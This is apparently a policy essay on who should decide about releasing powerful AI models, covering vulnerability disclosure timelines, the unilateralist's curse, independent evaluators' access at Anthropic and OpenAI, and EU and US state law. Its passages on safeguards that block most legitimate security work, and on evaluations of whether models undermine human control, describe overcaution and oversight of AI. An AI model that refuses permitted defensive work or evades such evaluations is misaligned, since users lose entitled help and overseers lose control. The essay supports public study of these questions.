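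Anthropic's partners have probably found many more flaws than its open-source programme. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the company's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. To apply the formula, we would also need the number repaired and the time each repair took. When it announced new programmes for open-source software and critical infrastructure in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

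The US government has also tried to speed up repairs. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes the most urgent ones to those who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times, so it is not evidence that the scheme works.

### From publication to attack

Publishing a patch can help attackers too, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the update.

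By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks for only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. The Hacker News identifies them as one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in Rejetto's file-sharing server.

This is reassuring, but it has several possible explanations. Users may have installed the patches in time, the flaws may be of little use to criminals, or attackers may have had easier options among the 93,450 flaws published that year. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. The count leaves out flaws that Anthropic has found but not published, including most of those its partners would least want an attacker to rediscover. It also doesn't measure how long the attackers took in the two known cases.

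Anthropic evidently thinks that secrecy is losing some of its value. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, starting in 2027, and to 45 for others. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

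The shorter deadline is sensible if maintainers can keep up. At a rate of 26 patches a year, they would finish 88 percent of repairs within 30 days. At 0.5 a year, they would finish 4 percent, and if Anthropic published every flaw at the deadline, attackers would learn about the other 96 percent before users had a patch. Under the old 90-day deadline, these slower maintainers would still have finished only about 12 percent. A shorter deadline may push vendors to give repairs a higher priority, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to make them.

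### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need to know and that nobody has yet measured:

1. how long capable adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
2. how long different kinds of defenders take to get one legally, and what it costs them
3. how long defenders need to turn access to a model into tested and installed protection
4. how many attackers would act only if a model were easy to get, and how much harm they would do
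5. how much protection additional defenders provide, and how the cost of using a model for attack compares with the cost of using it for defence
6. how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether responders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

The lag between open and closed models does not settle the first of these. An adversary might steal a closed model months before an open one caught up, or take months to build a working attack after downloading the open one. The fourth may be the hardest to measure because it concerns people who have not yet attacked anyone. It is also one of the inputs that most affect which policy is better.

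Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 offensive security tasks under different levels of access. The Hacker News reports that the public safeguards blocked all of them at the first prompt, and the level intended for defensive work blocked 46. The level for authorised attack testing blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Vetting therefore makes a large difference to what someone can do with the model. The test did not measure how much honest work the public safeguards prevent, although Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that they block most security work.

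The third quantity should be the easiest to measure. Anthropic's partners know when they received access, when they confirmed each flaw and when they installed the fix. The company already surveys them to count the flaws they have found, so it could ask for those dates too.

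## Who should decide, and under what rules?

A developer that had all six of Commey's measurements would still have to decide whether to release its model, and several developers may face the same decision at once. If one of them publishes the weights, it no longer matters that the others held back, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member can act on behalf of the whole group, the group acts too often, even if every member cares only about the common good. Suppose five developers have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is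 about 41 percent. With ten developers, it is about 65 percent.

This can happen even if no developer is greedy or careless. Their estimates may be right on average, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but only one of them, a grazier named Thomas Austin, had to think it was a good idea. Rabbits became one of the country's most hated pests.

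The 41 percent figure holds only if the developers' mistakes are independent. AI companies use similar tests and hire from one another, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 percent however many developers there were. The true figure is probably between 10 and 41 percent.

### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the evidence is dangerous, or when the parties don't know who else is facing the decision. For example, a company that has secretly found a weakness in a cipher cannot easily ask others whether they have found it too.

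A developer that is alone in favouring a release can also treat the others' disagreement as evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five developers independently judges correctly 90 percent of the time. One thinks the release is good and the other four think it is harmful. If the release were good, the chance of this split would be 0.9 × 0.1^4, or 0.00009. If it were harmful, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.9^4, or about 0.066, which is 729 times as large, so the lone supporter should almost certainly defer to the other four.

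A developer that doesn't know what the others think can still require a higher estimated value before releasing than it would if it were alone. Its decision matters only if all the others decide against release, so it should estimate the value of release on the assumption that they have. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations above zero for each of two agents and to one standard deviation for each of four.

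If several careful rivals have had a similar model for months and none has released it, their restraint is evidence that release would be a mistake. It also weakens the claim that others would release the capability anyway.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this reasoning reliably, so they also propose rules under which developers keep their opinions but let someone else decide. The group could take a majority vote, defer to existing laws and customs, or, as a deliberately silly example, let its tallest member decide. With five developers and the same 10 percent chance of error, the choice of rule makes a large difference.

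| Rule for deciding | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree to release | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, where an action needs everyone's consent and the most pessimistic member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues' example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A joint pause in AI development has the same weakness, since one developer can spoil it by carrying on, even if all its rivals want the pause. That developer may also be able to release a model that all its rivals would withhold.

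A majority vote looks best in the table, but somebody has to choose the voters. A vote among developers able to release a model leaves out companies that thought it too dangerous to build, so the remaining voters may be too optimistic. It also leaves out everyone else the release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't resolve them. They also consider excluding a participant that wants to vote but won't abide by a vote it loses, because it would influence the others without giving up anything itself.

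In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find this harder to copy because they compete for customers and investors, and an agreement between competitors to delay products may raise antitrust problems. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that by September 2026 members of Congress had written the antitrust bill the companies had asked for, but that the House was instead due to vote that week on who should pay for electricity infrastructure.

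### Leakers and mavericks

A disadvantage of deferring to the group is that the group may be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Many scientific and political advances also began with people who ignored their contemporaries.

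Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures. They add that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, since many people outside the government would have wanted to read the papers. They also accept that the curse may sometimes have helped by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

Their second reply is the most useful for AI. Ellsberg revealed what a government was hiding from the people it governed, whereas someone who leaks a model's weights gives strangers a tool. An employee who thinks a company is hiding a danger can usually tell a regulator or the public about it without releasing the model or the attack the model discovered. Protecting whistleblowers therefore doesn't require letting any employee release the capability.

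### When the decision makes money

The developers in these examples have so far cared only about the public, but real developers also gain or lose money. Suppose a release would do net harm of 10 units, and developers' estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 10. A developer with no financial interest would release the model 16 percent of the time, and at least one of five such developers would release it 58 percent of the time. If each also expected a private gain worth 5 units and counted it as a benefit, those figures would rise to 31 and 84 percent.

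Developers can also have a financial reason to withhold a model. A developer that restricts access can charge more for it, choose its customers and keep rivals from studying the model. Suppose a release would do 10 units of net good, but each developer would gain 5 units by withholding. A lone developer would wrongly withhold the model 31 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent without the financial interest. But if five developers had similar models, the chance that all of them withheld would be only 0.3 percent.

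A financial interest in release does the most damage when many developers have a capability, while an interest in withholding matters most when only one has it. Anthropic was close to being the only one when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, so it owed outsiders a fuller explanation than it would have if several developers had been its equals. A company that publishes an open model to win users or undercut a rival's prices deserves more scrutiny when several others could do the same, because the least cautious of them will decide whether the capability is released.

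Decisions that go against a company's interest are the best evidence that it is not acting only for profit. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up part of its lead is hard to check, because outsiders can't easily measure a lead that a company might have had. A company could make such claims easier to believe by writing down its criteria for release before it knows how profitable the model will be.

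### What METR could not publish

A company could also let outsiders examine its evidence. The fullest attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how it worked. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

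METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described this as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

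Anthropic's reason is plausible, because if it has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the details could help less careful developers as well as reviewers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues more generally that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

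But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Cotra (2026) raised a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, before METR's report appeared. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have valuable work to do, but argues that the science of AI loss of control is too immature for anyone simply to verify a company's claims. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before they can develop standards. METR's report supports this objection. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have interpreted it differently.

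Even so, the review revealed information that Anthropic's public report left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

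The public version sounds more certain than the other, though the two do not contradict each other. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is one of the thresholds that trigger Anthropic's conditional promises to delay. METR could report the difference only because it had read both versions and could publish what it found.

Anthropic could reduce doubt about its redactions without making its research methods public by showing the full report to a second evaluator or a public agency and letting that body say whether each important redaction was necessary. METR already has the right to disclose that a redaction exists, but readers can't tell from that whether the company had a good reason for it.

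### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside review also depends on employees being willing to talk to reviewers. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

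OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a later statement, reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

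The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI orally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their joint letter said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

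The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous findings needs rules about who may share them, and it may be unable to describe a breach without revealing more. The same confidentiality would also hide an unfair dismissal. If staff believe they could be dismissed for talking to an auditor, some will say less, whether or not that is why these three were dismissed.

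The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as one of four outside assessors in November, but critics thought the assessors could see too little.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the other three as Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The company's protocols cover on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

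Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. Von Arx said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

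OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. A company has good reason to start cautiously when it gives outsiders access to its most valuable secrets. But a list of approved employees is a poor safeguard if the company wants to hide something, because the company chooses who is on it.

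Apollo did negotiate the important right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In the pilot, six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that, according to researchers at Nightingale, the limits on Apollo's work could prevent it from reaching a definite finding. If so, Apollo can at least use its right to describe them to keep readers from mistaking an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

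In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Both descriptions could be true, because companies pledged less in the accord than Altman had offered.

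### What the law can stop

Voluntary review leaves the final decision with the developer. The European Union has done the most to change that. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary but helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories must reduce them, restrict the model or withdraw it.

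The developer writes the criteria and makes that judgement, but its decision is not final. Under the AI Act, the Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine one that refuses. For an open model, that power is useful mainly before release.

The code requires a model's risk to be acceptable, and it makes no exception for a model that is especially useful or a developer whose rivals are careless. It allows lighter assessment of a model that is as safe as an earlier reference model, but only if the reference model's own risks are acceptable.

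California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and describe their risk assessments when they launch a model. The state cannot forbid a release just because the model is dangerous, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework, including by releasing a model that the framework prohibits.

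That is a weak deterrent for a company that can rewrite the framework. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days after a significant change to publish the new text and its reasons, so people could download a model before they learned that the rule had changed. The fine is also small compared with the European maximum of 3 percent of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

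SB 53 does not tell developers how to weigh benefits or competition, so a framework may contain a competitor clause. It does limit one version of the claim that a capability is available anyway. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a library book or another source that is not a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI that chatbots run on. A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion by showing only that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

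The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the ban, a court or regulator would have had to consider what counts as unreasonable, and a developer might have argued that the benefits justified the risk.

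The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but a yearly audit may come months after an irreversible release.

| Rule | Can it stop a release? | May a developer count benefits or rivals' conduct? |
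|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, through the Commission | The test is whether the risk is acceptable, with no exception for either |
| California, SB 53 | No, but it can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework | Yes, if the framework says so |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, since the amendments removed the ban | Left to the framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, though it adds audits | Left to the framework |

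None of these rules provides a procedure for a developer that believes an emergency justifies breaking its framework. In the three states, the developer can change the framework and explain the change afterwards, so it is the first to judge its own claim of necessity. A better rule would let the developer ask a regulator for a temporary exception, with a decision within days and a public explanation once that was safe.

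State law only partly protects employees in Korbak's position. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so a company's own policy mostly determines what its staff may tell them.

### Consulting the government about ciphers

The US government has more influence over releases than state law suggests. Its June 2026 order led Anthropic to suspend two models within a day. When Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials about disclosing the cryptographic weaknesses, the government seems to have acted as an adviser. In their December statement, the companies do not say that the government ordered them to keep anything secret.

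This was better than letting two companies decide alone, because officials can warn the operators of military and government systems and don't profit from selling AI models. It also reduced the risk of the unilateralist's curse, since both companies followed the same disclosure plan.

But a government is not neutral either. The National Security Agency, which issued the public warning, both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications. A weak cipher makes interception easier until its users replace it. The agency's urgent call to switch ciphers suggests that it put defence first on this occasion, though outsiders cannot see what it advised the companies to leave out. Foreign users of the same ciphers could not vote in US elections, and most of their governments had no part in the decision.

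In 2017 the White House published the process and criteria that US agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Similar public criteria for handling dangerous findings that AI companies report would let people judge the procedure without learning the findings. The criteria could also require officials to reconsider each secret by a set date.

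### Amodei's bill and its critics

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress give the government a formal role. His outline has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

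Anthropic's own experiment with such a wait lasts 14 days, so Amodei is asking for a law that requires a delay four to six times longer than the company will adopt alone. This is consistent with the view that companies that hold back lose ground to rivals, since a law would impose the same delay on all of them. It also illustrates how little voluntary action may achieve without a law.

The proposal would help with the unilateralist's curse because the most optimistic developer could no longer go ahead alone. Outside testing and embedded evaluators would also give officials some of the evidence that companies now keep to themselves. But a regulator that can block training might be too cautious, and if it alone decided, its mistakes would stop every developer. Short deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

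David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, repeating his warning from the dispute over Chinese models that safety rules could protect large companies from competition. He had objected more specifically in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

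This objection has some force. If computing costs halve every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, so a fixed threshold will catch smaller and smaller companies. Compliance also takes a larger share of their revenue. Evaluators and audits costing $5 million a year would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion.

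California limits the burden on start-ups by reserving its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company that gives away its model's weights may earn little and so be exempt, even if the model is as dangerous as any on sale. A better bill would use computing power only to decide which models need a quick test, and impose the costly duties on those that test as dangerous. This would answer the complaint about start-ups without exempting releases of model weights, which nobody can reverse.

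Anthropic's interest in the bill is a reason to examine the bill's thresholds, but it does not show that the safety measures are unnecessary. Some of the measures would also constrain Anthropic more than most companies. For example, the 90-day wait before using a much stronger model would not affect a start-up that never trains one.

Republican leaders have preferred to leave safety to the companies. Saunders reports that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. That would be a good answer only if one company controlled the frontier.

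Amodei's bill is unlikely to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but that any law would have to survive a veto by a president whose administration favours light regulation. Londono hopes this will produce a modest law that deals with the main concerns.

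### Public control

Some legislators want much stricter rules than Amodei does. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute opposes the bill. Its paper *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) says the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing, and calls its measures some of the most radical in American legislative history.

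The best argument for public control is that the people at risk could influence the decision. Voters can remove a government that takes too many risks with their lives, but they can't remove a company's board. Public officials would also have less reason to confuse a firm's profits with the public interest.

However, a government that controlled the most capable models would itself hold a great deal of power, and could use them for surveillance or deny its critics access to them. A government could control releases with less power by licensing only a small class of dangerous ones, as Amodei's approach would allow, without owning the models or deciding what everyone else may compute. Courts and independent evaluators should be able to examine its refusals as well as its approvals.

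No national government can completely remove the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country decides by its own laws, the country that thinks best of a risky act will probably be the one to allow it. If five governments each have a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one wrongly allows a release is the same as for five developers with that error rate. Once one country allows a model's weights to be released openly, people in all the others can get them.

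Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help each government learn of an accident sooner, but it would give neither any say over what the other country's developers release.
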